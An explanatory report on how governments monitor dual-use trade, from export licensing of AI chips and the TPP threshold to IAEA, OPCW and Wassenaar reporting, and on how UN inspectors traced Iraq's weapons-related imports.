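# Monitoring dual-use trade through intermediaries and undeclared channels, from weapons technology to AI chips and cloud computing

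## What is monitored when dual-use technology crosses a border?

Dual-use items are goods, software or technology with both civilian and military or weapons uses. Companies trade most of them openly, but governments ask exporters to get permission before certain items leave the country, because the same shipment could supply a factory or a weapons programme. The laws and offices that do this work are usually called export control.

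Héau, Maletta and Brockmann's *Export Control*, a unit of a partly EU-funded online course on non-proliferation, gives triethanolamine as an example of a dual-use good. Soap and cosmetics makers use this chemical widely, but it is also a precursor of mustard gas. Rockets that launch satellites are also dual-use, since they share much of their technology with ballistic missiles.

Officials use control lists that describe each controlled item by technical parameters such as purity, range or speed. Supplier states agree on common lists in four informal groups: the Nuclear Suppliers Group, the Australia Group (chemical and biological items), the Missile Technology Control Regime and the Wassenaar Arrangement (conventional arms and related technology). Each state then writes the lists into its own law and makes its own licensing decisions. A buyer can avoid a list by ordering something just below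 the threshold or too new to appear. Many states therefore add a catch-all control, under which an exporter may need a licence even for an unlisted item if the authorities or the exporter learn of a likely weapons use. Héau and colleagues point out that catch-all controls are only as effective as the government's intelligence and the exporter's diligence.

The US Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), which administers controls on dual-use exports, treats any shipment or transmission out of the United States, by any means, as an export. It also treats the release of controlled technology or source code to a foreign person inside the country as an export.

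### One lawful shipment

Imagine a hospital group in Thailand that wants to train software to read medical scans. It orders four servers, each holding eight Nvidia H100 chips, from a distributor in Singapore, and the distributor buys them from a manufacturer in the United States. The servers fly to Singapore, where handlers move them to a second aircraft bound for Bangkok. That stop is a transshipment: goods move through a country on the way elsewhere, often without a formal import there. (If the servers stayed on board the first aircraft, customs officials would speak of transit.)

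The manufacturer needs a licence for Thailand despite the stop on the way. *Reexport* (2021), an entry in Stanford University's export guidance, explains that goods unloaded in one country and reloaded for another count as exports to the second. In November 2026, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) added Thailand and four other countries to the agency's licence requirement for advanced AI chips. The stated reason was a raised risk of diversion, the movement of an item to a user or use other than the one declared or authorised.

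Several documents accompany the servers, and no single office reads all of them.

| Document | Who produces it | Who reads it | What it records |
|---|---|---|---|
| End-user certificate | The hospital group | The distributor and manufacturer; BIS, if the manufacturer submits it | The user, the place and the intended use |
| Export licence | BIS, on the manufacturer's application | The manufacturer; US customs | The items, parties and destination that BIS has approved |
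| Export declaration | The manufacturer or its freight agent | US customs and statistics officials | The goods, their value and the consignee |
| Transshipment papers | The airline or freight agent | Singapore customs | The cargo and its route |
| Customs entry | The hospital group or its agent | Thai customs | The goods, their value and the importer |
| Invoice and delivery note | The distributor | The hospital group | What arrived, and who paid |

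An export licence is a government's permission, given before shipment, to send a controlled item to a named buyer or country. Licensing officers look mainly at the end user and the end use, and may consult a committee of defence, foreign and intelligence officials on sensitive cases. The Bureau of Industry and Security estimates in *Implementation of Additional Due Diligence Measures for Advanced Computing Integrated Circuits* (2025) that an exporter spends about half an hour on a licence application and three minutes on the electronic export declaration. Exporters must keep records for five years.

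The end-user certificate is a signed statement of who will use an item, where and for what. The American version is called the Statement by Ultimate Consignee and Purchaser. An older copy of its instructions, Chan Robles' *15 C.F.R. Supplement No. 3 to Part 748*, rules out a bank, freight forwarder or other intermediary as ultimate consignee, so the hospital group has to sign as the recipient and the Singapore distributor only as purchaser. The general requirement for the statement, in *§ 748.11 Statement by Ultimate Consignee and Purchaser* in the eCFR (the online edition of US federal regulations), covers only licence applications for certain major defence equipment. A chip exporter who holds one probably asked for it as part of the company's own checks.

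### Permission, information and checking

Governments have three tools for following a dual-use shipment, and people often confuse them. Licensing lets an official refuse a shipment before it moves. Notification means reporting a planned or completed transfer, which is not in itself a request for permission. Verification means checking whether the paperwork is true. In an end-use check, for example, officials visit the buyer before or after shipment to confirm who the buyer is, where the item is or how it is used.

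A small change to the example shows how the first two differ. If the hospital group belonged to a company with its headquarters in the United States, the servers could go to Thailand without a licence, and BIS would receive monthly reports instead, according to the law firm Katten's *Commerce Department Releases New Export Rules For Advanced AI Chips* (2026). BIS would still learn of the chips, but it would have given up the chance to stop them in advance because it considers diversion less likely when the parent company is American. International reporting regimes, in which states tell one another or a common body what they hold and trade, also rely mainly on this kind of information.

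Verification is the least common of the three. The United States has checked on exported military equipment abroad through its Blue Lantern programme since 1990, and in the last decade a growing number of European states have begun their own inspections. According to Héau and colleagues, most European visits target particular equipment and destinations where diversion looks more likely. Inspectors cost money, and host governments may resent them. Customs officers at the border also open only some of the riskiest consignments. Transfers of software and technical data may involve no physical consignment at all, since an engineer can email a blueprint.

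### Why the exporting country does most of the watching

Thai customs officers will check the servers when they land, but mostly for routine reasons of duty, safety and statistics. Washington decides whether this buyer should have these chips. This division of labour is normal in export control, and it follows from who has the technology and who worries about its spread. The members of the four supplier groups are mainly exporters and holders of key technology. They can refuse a sale while the goods are still in their own territory, and they usually have only a few manufacturers to deal with. An importing government has much less reason to object, because it generally wants its hospitals and factories to get what they ordered, and in the worst case it is itself the buyer that the exporter fears.

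Even the import documents that exist in this field serve the exporting side. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *BIS forms* page lists two that foreign suppliers may request from American importers, an International Import Certificate and a Delivery Verification Certificate. The second is meant to assure foreign governments that strategic goods bound for the United States have not gone elsewhere.

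Governments at the receiving end appear to be paying more attention to dual-use trade. United Nations Security Council Resolution 1540, adopted in 2004, requires every state to control materials related to nuclear, chemical and biological weapons, and European Union law covers brokering, transit and transshipment as well as exports. For AI chips, Malaysia's trade minister announced in November 2026 that data centres there will have to disclose their imports of graphics processors and their power use, according to The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026). That would give an importing government its own record to compare with what exporters report.

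Now suppose the distributor had bought the servers for its own stock in Singapore, under a licence that allowed this, and a customer in Indonesia wanted them a month later. Sending them there is a re-export, a shipment from the country that first received an item to another country. Under *§ 734.14 Reexport*, a Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) rule, US rules cover the re-export if they cover the item, and Indonesia is on the list of destinations that need a licence. The distributor must therefore apply to BIS, even though neither the seller nor the buyer is American and the goods are outside the United States.

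Singapore's law need not require anything similar. The United States adopted its AI chip controls unilaterally in October 2022, according to the law firm Holland & Knight's *Commerce Department Rolls Out Measures To Strengthen Export Controls On China* (2022). If another country's control list has no matching entry, a shipment that violates US law can be legal at the port it leaves, and customs officers there have no grounds to hold it.

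The United States bases its jurisdiction on the item and its technology. It controls goods of US origin and some that foreign factories make with US technology, even after they change hands. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) notes that the November 2026 control on data centres applies to later transfers whether or not the holder took part in the original sale. The United States has no officer at the foreign port with authority to stop a shipment, so it relies on the threat of restricting trade afterwards. BIS can put a foreign company on its Entity List, which restricts what suppliers may send to it, and the 2026 rule warns that countries that tolerate evasion could face import restrictions and new licence requirements. Such threats matter to a distributor that hopes to keep buying Nvidia chips, but much less to a shell company set up for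 one deal.

### AI chips as dual-use items

A chip that learns to recognise tumours can also learn to recognise targets. The Bureau of Industry and Security (2023) gave a broader justification when it revised the controls: advanced chips and supercomputers help states to develop weapons of mass destruction, advanced conventional weapons and high-tech surveillance, and AI models trained on such chips can improve the design and use of all of these. The 2026 rule adds cyber-espionage and disinformation to the list of worries. (Following an executive order, it uses the words "Super Intelligence" where earlier rules had "Artificial Intelligence".)

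AI chips are linked to weapons more loosely than the triethanolamine in the mustard gas case, which has to physically go into the weapon. A chip can stay in its rack in a civilian building and contribute only calculations. An inspector who finds the hospital's 32 chips at the location listed on the certificate still doesn't know what they compute.

US rules identify controlled items by an Export Control Classification Number, a five-character code. The two that matter most for AI are 3A090, which covers chips above a set limit, and 4A090, which covers computers, assemblies and components containing those chips, including servers. Related entries cover other kinds of equipment that contain such chips. Since 19 November 2026, these items have needed a licence for export to three US-listed groups of countries, which include China, and to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil. Holland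 & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026) also lists the United Arab Emirates, with an exception only for deals among approved companies. The rule that introduced these requirements also removed a worldwide licence requirement dating from January 2025, which BIS had never enforced.

Whether a chip falls under 3A090 depends chiefly on its total processing performance, or TPP. The formula in the Bureau of Industry and Security text is

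TPP = 2 × MacTOPS × bit length of the operation,

added up over all the processing units on the chip. MacTOPS is the theoretical peak number of multiply-accumulate computations, in trillions per second. One such computation multiplies two numbers and adds a third (A × B + C), and it makes up most of the work in training or running a neural network. The 2 is there because manufacturers by convention count the multiplication and the addition as two operations. The speed on a datasheet therefore already contains it, and in practice one multiplies the datasheet figure by the bit length.

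The bit length is the size of the numbers the chip multiplies. Chips can generally do more operations per second on shorter numbers, so a count of operations alone would depend on which format the manufacturer chose to advertise. Multiplying the count by the bit length largely removes this difference. In the rule's example, 600 trillion operations at 8 bits and 300 trillion at 16 bits both come to 4,800. If the formats still give different results, the highest one counts.

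Nvidia's H100, a data-centre chip introduced in 2022, performs about 989 trillion 16-bit operations a second. Its TPP is

989 × 16 = 15,824, or roughly 15,800.

The figure of 989 is for dense matrices. Some chips run faster on sparse matrices, in which many entries are zero and the hardware can skip them, but the rule excludes that extra speed.

The H100's TPP is more than three times the main 3A090 threshold of 4,800. A chip with a TPP of at least 1,600 also falls under the strictest paragraph if its performance density (TPP divided by the area of its advanced logic silicon in square millimetres) is at least 5.92. Without this second test, a designer could stay below 4,800 with a small, dense chip, and the customer could install more of them. A lower tier covers some less powerful chips, and the entry exempts chips below 4,800 that were not designed or marketed for data centres.

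BIS has since used TPP for other purposes. In January 2026 it moved applications to sell certain chips to China from a presumption of denial to case-by-case review, on conditions that include a TPP below 21,000 and a cap on memory bandwidth (Bureau of Industry and Security, 2026). Aggregate TPP is the sum over all the chips in an installation. The hospital's 32 chips have an aggregate TPP of about 506,000, while the November 2026 rule on remote access sets its threshold at 12 million, equivalent to about 750 H100s.

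### What a declaration can prove

The formula uses the highest speed that a chip's manufacturer gives in a manual or brochure, so the result is only as accurate as the manufacturer's claim. This is reasonable for a company like Nvidia, whose customers would soon notice a false figure. BIS trusts chip factories' customers less, so a factory that makes an advanced logic chip must presume that the chip falls under the strictest part of 3A090. The factory can overcome the presumption with a datasheet from a designer that meets BIS's criteria, or in some cases with an attestation that the finished chip stays under a set number of transistors, 30 billion in the basic case. An assurance from the end user is not enough. The 2026 rule narrowed these options further for designers in certain countries.

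There is no comparable test for most of what the hospital group signs. A declaration is a statement by a state or company to an authority about items held, made, exported or imported, and it proves only that someone made the statement. The Bureau of Industry and Security acknowledges this in its instructions for the consignee's statement. It accepts a name and address printed on company letterhead, but these are not evidence of who signed, where the goods will end up or what they are for.

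No single office holds all the records. BIS knows the hospital's name and its stated purpose, but does not routinely receive the Thai customs entry. Thai customs can record that four servers arrived without knowing the conditions of the American licence, and Singapore officials may have seen only a crate being moved between planes. The distributor knows who paid. If the servers left Bangkok by lorry a month later, every document in the table would still be accurate, and BIS would have no reason to reopen the file unless someone applied for a new licence or checked on the servers.

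## How do reporting regimes based on state declarations work?

American and Thai officials each hold part of the record of the hospital's servers, and no treaty requires them to compare what they hold. Treaties do create something like that duty for certain nuclear and chemical goods. States declare exports and imports to an international organisation, whose staff can compare the two sets of declarations and ask about differences. Under looser arrangements, governments report only to one another, or report on their laws and not on shipments.

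How much such a system can detect depends on whether both the exporting and importing countries report or only the exporter does, and on whether they report single consignments or yearly totals.

### Nuclear equipment

The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) verifies that states use nuclear material for peaceful purposes. Under a comprehensive safeguards agreement, a state without nuclear weapons declares its nuclear material and inspectors check the declaration. After the 1991 Gulf War, the agency found that Iraq had run a secret weapons programme at sites its routine inspections did not cover (Bureau of Industry and Security, *Additional Protocol Regulations*, 2008). Governments then negotiated a supplementary agreement, the Additional Protocol, under which states also report on equipment and activities that involve no nuclear material. Each state concludes its own version, based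 on the IAEA's *Model Protocol Additional to the Agreement(s)* (1997).

Article 2.a.(ix) of the model covers trade in the equipment listed in Annex II, such as reactor control rods and machines that chop up used fuel (IAEA, *1998 Protocol Addl to Safeguards Agreement Annexes*, 1998). For each export of a listed item, the exporting state tells the IAEA what the item is, how many it sent, where in the receiving state the buyer intends to use it, and the export date. Reports are due within sixty days of the end of each quarter, so a machine that leaves port on 2 January may not appear in one until 30 May. Even an earlier report would not let the IAEA stop the sale, because the report is only a notification.

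The importing state reports equipment only if the IAEA specifically asks it to confirm the exporter's information, and it then has sixty days to answer. The agency therefore gets a second record only for shipments it has chosen to ask about. Under the same protocol, both exporter and importer report raw uranium for non-nuclear uses every year by 15 May, once the quantity passes ten tonnes. The drafters evidently could have required two-sided reporting for equipment too, but chose not to.

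The protocol also bars the IAEA from "mechanistically or systematically" verifying the reports. Inspectors instead have a right of complementary access, which lets them visit for particular reasons, usually at 24 hours' notice. They can see imported equipment outside a declared nuclear site only if there is an unresolved question or an inconsistency in what the state has told them, and they must first give the state a chance to explain. Once there, they can look around, take environmental samples, measure radiation and examine production and shipping records.

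Suppose an exporter reports sending a fuel-chopping machine to a research centre, but the importing government, when asked, says that none arrived. The IAEA's fuller right of access applies to places the importing state has identified, so the denial excludes the research centre unless it is part of a declared site. The IAEA can still name any location for environmental sampling, but inspectors may look around there only if the samples don't resolve the question. A machine still in its crate will have left no traces of uranium or plutonium to sample.

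Governments depend on companies for most of this information. In the United States, firms send export reports to the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), along with import confirmations when the IAEA has asked for them. BIS and other agencies combine the reports into a national declaration. According to BIS, the government removes anything covered by a national security exclusion, which the US version of the protocol allows, before sending the declaration to the IAEA.

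As of 30 June 2025, 144 of the 191 states with a safeguards agreement had an Additional Protocol in force (IAEA, 2025). Joining is voluntary. Algeria signed a protocol in 2018 but had not brought it into force by the end of 2024 (IAEA, *Conclusion of Additional Protocols*, 2024). Iran applied its protocol provisionally but stopped in 2021 (Hiroshima for Peace, *Hiroshima Report 2024*, 2024). India's protocol is narrower than the model, but according to the IAEA (2014) it does include reports on equipment exports. A state with a protocol must report listed exports to every destination, but a recipient without one has no duty under the protocol to confirm that anything arrived.

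An additional protocol gives the IAEA a better chance of finding undeclared nuclear activity, but the agency often takes years to reach a conclusion. In 2024, 137 states had both a comprehensive safeguards agreement and an additional protocol in force. The IAEA concluded that all nuclear material in 75 of them had remained in peaceful use. For another 61, it reached that conclusion only about declared material, because it was still evaluating whether they had undeclared material.

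### Chemicals

The Chemical Weapons Convention, which has 193 member states, bans chemical weapons and requires governments to declare trade in the chemicals on three lists, called schedules. Governments send these declarations to the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW). Schedule 1 includes nerve and blister agents, which have few peaceful uses. Schedules 2 and 3 contain chemicals that industry uses more widely, many of which are precursors to chemical weapons. Triethanolamine, which is used in soap, is on Schedule 3 because it is a precursor to a nitrogen mustard, a blister agent.

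According to the treaty text published by the OPCW, a state may transfer Schedule 1 chemicals only to another member, and only for research, medical, pharmaceutical or protective purposes. The recipient may not pass them on to a third state. Both governments must notify the OPCW at least 30 days before the transfer. American companies must notify the Bureau of Industry and Security 45 days ahead, according to the bureau's *General Information and Overview of the Chemical Weapons Convention Regulations*. This leaves the government about two weeks to pass the notice on. After the end of the year, both states declare the transfer again, with its quantity, recipient and purpose. The OPCW therefore receives up to four statements about one transfer, two of them before it takes place.

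Trade in Schedule 2 and 3 chemicals is far too large for governments to report each transfer separately. Member states declared transfers of about 569,000 tonnes of Schedule 3 chemicals for 2023 (OPCW, 2025). Each government instead adds up how much of each chemical its companies imported from and exported to each partner country during the year, and sends the totals to the OPCW in The Hague by the end of the following March. The OPCW's *Form 3.1.1 Aggregate National Data* (2013) has a block for each partner country and a box to tick for tonnes or kilograms.

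A national total covers only the companies the government knows about. The British authority collects data from about 350 organisations a year, according to the UK government's *Annual Report for 2025 on the Operation of the Chemical Weapons Act*, and its total omits the imports of any trading firm it doesn't know about.

Inspectors are also unlikely to find a firm that buys and resells chemicals without producing, processing or consuming them, because they visit chemical plants and such a firm has none. The UK government tells companies that supplying figures for the national total does not automatically open them to inspection. In 2024 the OPCW inspected 42 of the 229 Schedule 2 sites open to inspection and 10 of the 374 Schedule 3 sites, as well as a few Schedule 1 facilities and many other chemical plants. Inspectors recorded no uncertainties at any of the 200 facilities, but in 108 cases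 they recommended that the declaration give more information, and three times a paperwork error led them to a plant that was not open to inspection.

Late or absent declarations also cause problems. In 2024, 102 states declared their activities for 2023, and 76 of them met the deadline. By 21 April 2026, three weeks after the latest deadline, the OPCW (2026) had received 72 declarations for 2025. The OPCW (2025) notes that states with nothing to declare need not say so, although some do voluntarily. When a government sends nothing, the OPCW cannot tell from that alone whether the state had no trade or failed to report it.

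### Looser arrangements

The Wassenaar Arrangement, the supplier group for conventional arms and related dual-use technology, has no inspectors, and its members report only to one another. Twice a year they report in aggregate the licences they have refused to non-members for items on the common dual-use list. For items on a shorter sensitive list, they report each refusal separately within 60 days and also give aggregate figures for the sales they have allowed. A member that approves a sale another member refused in the previous three years must report that too, but only after the decision. Other members can complain or take the information into account in their own licensing, but they cannot veto the sale.

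The buyer's government usually has no part in this exchange, so there is no second account to compare with the exporting government's. The exchange also may not cover controls that one member has adopted alone, as the United States did for AI chips in 2022.

European Union governments decide on licences themselves under Regulation 2021/821 and send data on their decisions to the European Commission, which publishes an annual report. The data show how many licences governments granted and refused, for what kinds of items and for which destinations. But a company may ship less than its licence allows, or nothing at all, and sales that need no licence do not appear in the data.

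Licensing requirements also vary between member states. The EU's common rules let each government extend the catch-all control to exporters who merely suspect that an unlisted item is meant for a weapons use. The Official Journal of the European Union's *Information Note* (2026) shows that 15 of the 27 members have done so, as have two of Belgium's regions, while 11 members, including Germany, France and the Netherlands, have not. An exporter's suspicion about an unlisted pump could therefore lead to a licence application in Italy but leave no record in Germany. Fifteen members have also extended their controls on brokers to unlisted items, though the two groups differ slightly. Agence Europe (2026) reported that the Commission opened a consultation in July 2026 on how well the regulation works.

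Reports under Security Council Resolution 1540 contain even less information about actual trade. The resolution calls on states to report the steps they have taken, or plan to take, to keep weapons materials away from terrorists and other non-state groups. A UN committee uses the reports to fill in a table of each country's laws and controls, and tries to match gaps with offers of help. The Stimson Center's *Integrated Implementation of Strategic Trade Control Regimes* cites the committee's 2016 review, which found that many states still had a lot to do on export controls. An exporter can learn from a 1540 report that the destination country has no law on re-exports, but not whether a particular shipment arrived.

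### Approval instead of reporting: the Iran channel

The 2015 nuclear deal with Iran set up a procurement channel for approving sales to Iran of listed nuclear and nuclear-related dual-use items. A government whose company wanted to sell such an item had to send a proposal to the UN Security Council, with details of the end user and end use. A working group of the countries in the deal reviewed the proposal, and if it recommended approval, the recommendation took effect unless the Council acted against it within five working days. The channel covered sales to Iran's civilian industries as well as its nuclear programme. Iran also agreed to let the IAEA visit the places where it used specially designed nuclear items, and to let exporting governments check on the dual-use items.

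Requiring approval makes evidence much easier to interpret. When two reports under the Additional Protocol disagree, the IAEA has to work out why, and the reason may be harmless. But if a listed item turned up in Iran after the deal began and the Council had not approved the sale, the sale broke the rules whatever the buyer wanted the item for, unless one of the deal's few exemptions applied. Somebody still had to find the item, because a seller willing to ignore the channel was unlikely to report the shipment.

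The arrangement also depended on a political bargain that did not last. The United States left the deal in 2018, although the channel remained. In August 2025 Britain, France and Germany started the "snapback" procedure, which restores earlier UN sanctions without a new vote. The sanctions came back into force at the end of September. The U.S. government's *U.S. Statement* (2025) to the IAEA's board that November treats the old resolutions as fully back in effect, while Iran, Russia and China reject the procedure as invalid. For governments that accept it, broad bans on nuclear-related supplies have replaced the channel.

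### Comparing the two sides

When both countries report their trade, officials can make a mirror comparison between one country's reported exports and its partner's reported imports. Suppose country A reports exporting 100 tonnes of triethanolamine to country B, and B reports importing 60 tonnes from A. Someone may have diverted the other 40 tonnes to a weapons programme, but there are several more ordinary possible explanations for the gap.

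| Explanation | What happened to the 40 tonnes | Evidence that would support it |
|---|---|---|
| Timing | They left A in December and reached B in January | Shipping dates; B's figure for the next year is 40 tonnes higher than A's |
| Threshold | Two small firms in B bought 20 tonnes each, and B only collects reports from firms that import more than 30 | The exporter's customer list; the small firms' delivery notes |
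| Classification | They were water: A counted 100 tonnes of solution, B the 60 tonnes of chemical in it | The concentration on the datasheet or invoice |
| Transit | They travelled through country C, and B recorded them as imports from C | B's declared imports from C; the transport papers |
| Diversion | They went to a user that nobody declared | No trace of arrival; a named buyer who never placed the order; payments or deliveries that lead elsewhere |

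Timing is the easiest of these explanations to test, because it only requires waiting for the next year's figures. If A reports 100 tonnes one year and 80 the next, while B reports 60 and then 120, both total 180 and the gap has closed. A gap of 40 tonnes in the same direction every year needs another explanation, because shipments arriving late from one December should offset those arriving late from the next.

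Transit can be hard to tell from diversion. Goods that A recorded as bound for B may change ships in B's port and go on to a fourth country, E, without ever formally entering B. If the exporter knew about E and had permission to sell there, A has recorded the wrong destination. If the exporter believed that the goods would stay in B, someone has diverted them. The yearly totals are identical in both cases, so telling them apart requires the sales contract and the end-user certificate.

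Companies, carriers and customs offices hold almost everything in the right-hand column of the table. The OPCW has the totals and must ask governments to look for the rest. Its *Declarations Handbook* (2013) includes an annex on resolving discrepancies, and its staff follow up on them with the states concerned.

The latest published figures, from declarations for 2023, show 1,613 transfers of Schedule 2 and 3 chemicals between member states, 807 of them above the threshold for declaration. (A "transfer" here is presumably a year's trade in one chemical between two countries, since that is what governments declare.) The OPCW found discrepancies between the two sides' declarations in 567 of the 807, or 70 per cent, involving 89 states. For Schedule 1 chemicals, by contrast, both sides had notified and declared 28 of the 29 transfers, and only the recipient had reported the other.

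It would be odd to read the 70 per cent as a sign of widespread diversion. Late forms, differing thresholds and mixtures could produce very many mismatches by themselves. The trouble is that with so many of them, a mismatch hardly helps to find the rare case that matters. Suppose that one transfer in a hundred involves diversion, that diversion always produces a mismatch, and that 70 per cent of honest transfers produce one too. The chance that a mismatched transfer involves diversion is then

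0.01 ÷ (0.01 + 0.99 × 0.70) ≈ 0.014,

or 1.4 per cent, barely more than before anyone compared the figures. If honest transfers mismatched only once in 29 times, as in Schedule 1, the same sum would give about 23 per cent. Twenty-nine transfers are a small sample, and the one-in-a-hundred starting point is invented, but the difference is large enough to suggest where effort would pay. Getting governments to count in the same way would probably make diversion easier to find than collecting more declarations of the present quality.

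The importing state may also report more than the exporting state. If B reports importing 100 tonnes from A but A reports exporting only 60, the full 100 tonnes apparently arrived. An exporter in A may have shipped 40 tonnes without telling the authorities, or B may have recorded goods from elsewhere as coming from A.

### What both sides leave out

A declaration can be useful even if the state making it is dishonest, because it commits the government to an account that others can later contradict. The best-documented example concerns weapons sites rather than trade. Syria joined the Chemical Weapons Convention in 2013 and declared its chemical weapons programme. OPCW experts compared the declaration with what they found on the ground, and by the end of 2024 Syria had amended it 20 times. The amendments added a production facility, four research and development facilities, work on six chemical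 warfare agents and a substantial quantity of munitions.

Without Syria's original declaration, the experts would have had much less basis for questioning the government. In 2018, for example, inspectors detected a Schedule 2 chemical at a research centre in Barzah. Because Syria had described its activities there, the government had to answer a formal question about the finding.

Syria's answers did not satisfy the inspectors. The question about Barzah was still open in November 2024, as were 19 of the 26 issues that the OPCW had raised about the declaration since 2014. The OPCW (2026) still describes the original declaration as neither accurate nor complete. In the organisation's view, the fall of the Syrian government in December 2024 finally gave it a chance to establish the full extent of the programme. The declaration let inspectors show that Syria's account was wrong, but it gave them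 no way to force the government to correct it.

Critics of declarations have a stronger case on trade, because a mirror comparison can reveal a hidden shipment only if the exporter or the importer reports it. If the exporter in A and the importer in B both fail to report 40 tonnes, each government leaves them out and the totals still agree. The two governments' reports are independent only if the companies supplying the data are, and a buyer and seller in the same scheme have the same reason to hide the trade. The comparison also misses unlisted chemicals and diversion after import. If B's importer honestly reports 100 tonnes and secretly sells 40 of them abroad a month later, the figures for trade between A and B still match.

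Declarations therefore work reasonably well against a careless company or a single dishonest one, but poorly when a buyer and seller cooperate to deceive. Catching them takes a record that neither controls, such as a carrier's manifest, a bank transfer or an inspector's count at the place of use. There are no treaty declarations for AI chips, so researchers have had to use customs data that governments collect for other purposes. In the 1990s the UN tried to combine reports from both sides of a trade with its own inspections in one country, Iraq.

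## What did the UN's monitoring of Iraq's imports catch and miss?

After the 1991 Gulf War, the UN Security Council banned Iraq from having nuclear, chemical or biological weapons, or ballistic missiles with a range of more than 150 kilometres. The IAEA handled nuclear inspections, and the Council created the UN Special Commission (UNSCOM) to cover the other banned weapons. At the end of 1999, the UN Monitoring, Verification and Inspection Commission (UNMOVIC) replaced UNSCOM. From 1996, Iraq and its suppliers' governments had to tell the UN in advance about dual-use goods bound for Iraq, and inspectors based in Baghdad could check for the goods when they arrived.

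### How Iraq bought before 1991

Iraq's weapons programmes depended heavily on imports. According to UNMOVIC's *Iraq's procurement for its weapons of mass destruction programmes* (2005), more than 200 foreign suppliers provided major items for Iraq's chemical, biological and missile programmes between the mid-1970s and 1990. About 80 branches of foreign banks took part in the transactions, and dozens of transshipment companies helped deliver the goods. Iraq imported about 95 per cent of the precursors for its chemical weapons. Only some of the suppliers knew what their goods were for.

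Outsiders cannot check these figures deal by deal because UNMOVIC left out the names of suppliers and their countries. The information comes from a declaration Iraq made in 2002, according to a note in *Iraq's Procurement Activities*, a chapter of UNMOVIC's compendium on the programmes.

At first Iraq had little reason to hide its purchases, because there were no international controls on dual-use chemical and biological goods or on missile technology. Iraqi agencies opened bank accounts, signed contracts with manufacturers and usually left the shipping to the seller. After UN investigators found in 1984 that chemical weapons had been used in the Iran-Iraq war, several governments began to license exports of certain chemicals. From 1985 they coordinated their controls through the Australia Group, and in 1987 seven states set up the Missile Technology Control Regime.

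The controls worked to a degree, and Iraq later acknowledged that they had significantly affected its programmes. Its chemical weapons programme ran short of precursors, and its biological programme failed to buy fermenters for a dedicated weapons plant. The controls also hampered work on a two-stage missile that Iraq was developing with another country.

Iraq responded by buying through brokers with offices in third countries, as other procurement networks have done. The brokers dealt with both Iraqi front companies and foreign trading companies, so the manufacturer never met an Iraqi customer. False end-user certificates named buyers outside Iraq. Freight handlers moved the goods through several countries to one of Iraq's neighbours, where an Iraqi shipping company picked them up. Iraq obtained over 1,000 tonnes of precursors this way, including several hundred tonnes of one key chemical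 from a supplier who had received a false certificate. The longer chains cost much more. Iraq also switched to suppliers in countries without controls, bought more than it needed to build up stocks, and tried to buy foreign companies that owned the technology it wanted.

The biological programme took much of its production equipment from Iraqi facilities that had imported it for legitimate purposes. In 1990 the ministry in charge of military industry also took over a foot-and-mouth vaccine plant that a foreign contractor had built, and used it to produce biological warfare agents. An end-user certificate for the plant's equipment could therefore have been true when it was signed.

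### Working backwards from the goods

When UNSCOM arrived in 1991, it knew little about Iraq's weapons programmes. Iraq's declarations were incomplete, and UNMOVIC believed this was partly because Iraq wanted to protect its suppliers. But the inspectors could reconstruct many purchases, because each one had left traces in several countries.

At first, their main source was the governments of countries that had sold to Iraq. They also contacted suppliers directly and received intelligence from UN members. Inside Iraq, they copied serial numbers from machines and shipping marks from crates, which often included a code for the end user. They searched ministries and trading companies for contracts, and visited bank branches, where the codes on accounts and letters of credit identified the organisation that had paid. They interviewed everyone from senior managers to the lorry drivers who had made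 the deliveries. When Iraq's account of its chemical imports remained vague, UNSCOM (1994) suggested that the officials involved meet to try to reconstruct the figures.

Iraq knew that the inspectors had information from some suppliers, but not which ones or how much, so it often named suppliers the inspectors had never heard of. Keeping its information secret therefore helped UNSCOM discover more suppliers. UNSCOM also needed secrecy because governments were reluctant to share sensitive records with an organisation that might leak them.

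Purchase records helped inspectors force Iraq to admit that it had a biological weapons programme. Inspectors found packaging from bacterial growth media, the nutrients in which laboratories grow bacteria, and traced it to the supplier, who told them which types Iraq had bought and in what quantities. Inspectors used the figures to press Iraq, which until then had denied having any such programme. UNSCOM (1996) recounts that Iraq admitted to an offensive programme in July 1995 but still denied having put the agents into weapons. It dropped that denial only after Hussein Kamel, the general who had run its military industries, defected to Jordan in August 1995.

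Supplier records also helped inspectors identify dozens of pieces of undeclared chemical equipment. A former missile supplier provided quantities and serial numbers, which inspectors could use to work out how many missiles should be left.

Some governments never answered UNSCOM's requests. In 1996, UNSCOM complained that missing information, especially about large deliveries of precursors and munitions, was seriously delaying its work. UNMOVIC later said such gaps existed because governments and suppliers were unwilling to reveal how they had helped Iraq. In December 1998, more than seven years after the first inspections, a team showed Iraqi officials documents about an import of growth media that Iraq had never declared. Iraq then admitted the import, according to UNSCOM's *Report of the Executive Chairman on the activities of the Special Commission* (1999).

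### How the notification system worked

The Council imposed broad trade sanctions on Iraq in 1990. It expected to ease them eventually, and in 1991 it asked for a way to monitor the dual-use trade that would follow. *Letter dated 7 December 1995* (Eitel, 1995, UN document S/1995/1017) gave the Council a design that the sanctions committee, UNSCOM and the IAEA had prepared together. The Council approved the design in Resolution 1051 in March 1996.

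By then the need was more urgent, because some dual-use goods, such as vaccines, were already entering Iraq legally and the Council had decided to let Iraq sell oil to pay for humanitarian supplies.

Suppose that an Iraqi vaccine plant wanted to order a fermenter on the UN's lists:

1. The Iraqi government sent a notification to the UN's monitoring centre in Baghdad, as early in the deal as it could. The centre passed it to a joint unit of UNSCOM and the IAEA in New York.
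2. The joint unit gave the transaction its own number, and Iraq passed this on to the supplier.
3. Before shipment, the supplier's government sent the joint unit a separate notification. It named the supplier, the item, the end user or consignee and the expected shipping date.
4. The fermenter travelled from the border to the plant with copies of its papers. Inspectors could tag it on arrival and check later that it was still there.
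5. Both governments reported any substantial change to the deal, and Iraq had to report the fermenter again if it ever exported it.

The UN Security Council stressed in its *Security Council Resolution on approval of the mechanism for monitoring Iraqi imports* (1996) that the system was not an international licensing regime. But while sanctions lasted, the sanctions committee still had to approve sales, so in practice Iraq needed permission.

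The transaction number let staff in New York match the supplier's form to Iraq's, even if the supplier called the machine a bioreactor and Iraq called it a fermentation vessel. Staff could also see that a shipment was late without waiting for the next year's figures. The OPCW, which compares yearly totals of traded chemicals, still has trouble matching the two sides' reports.

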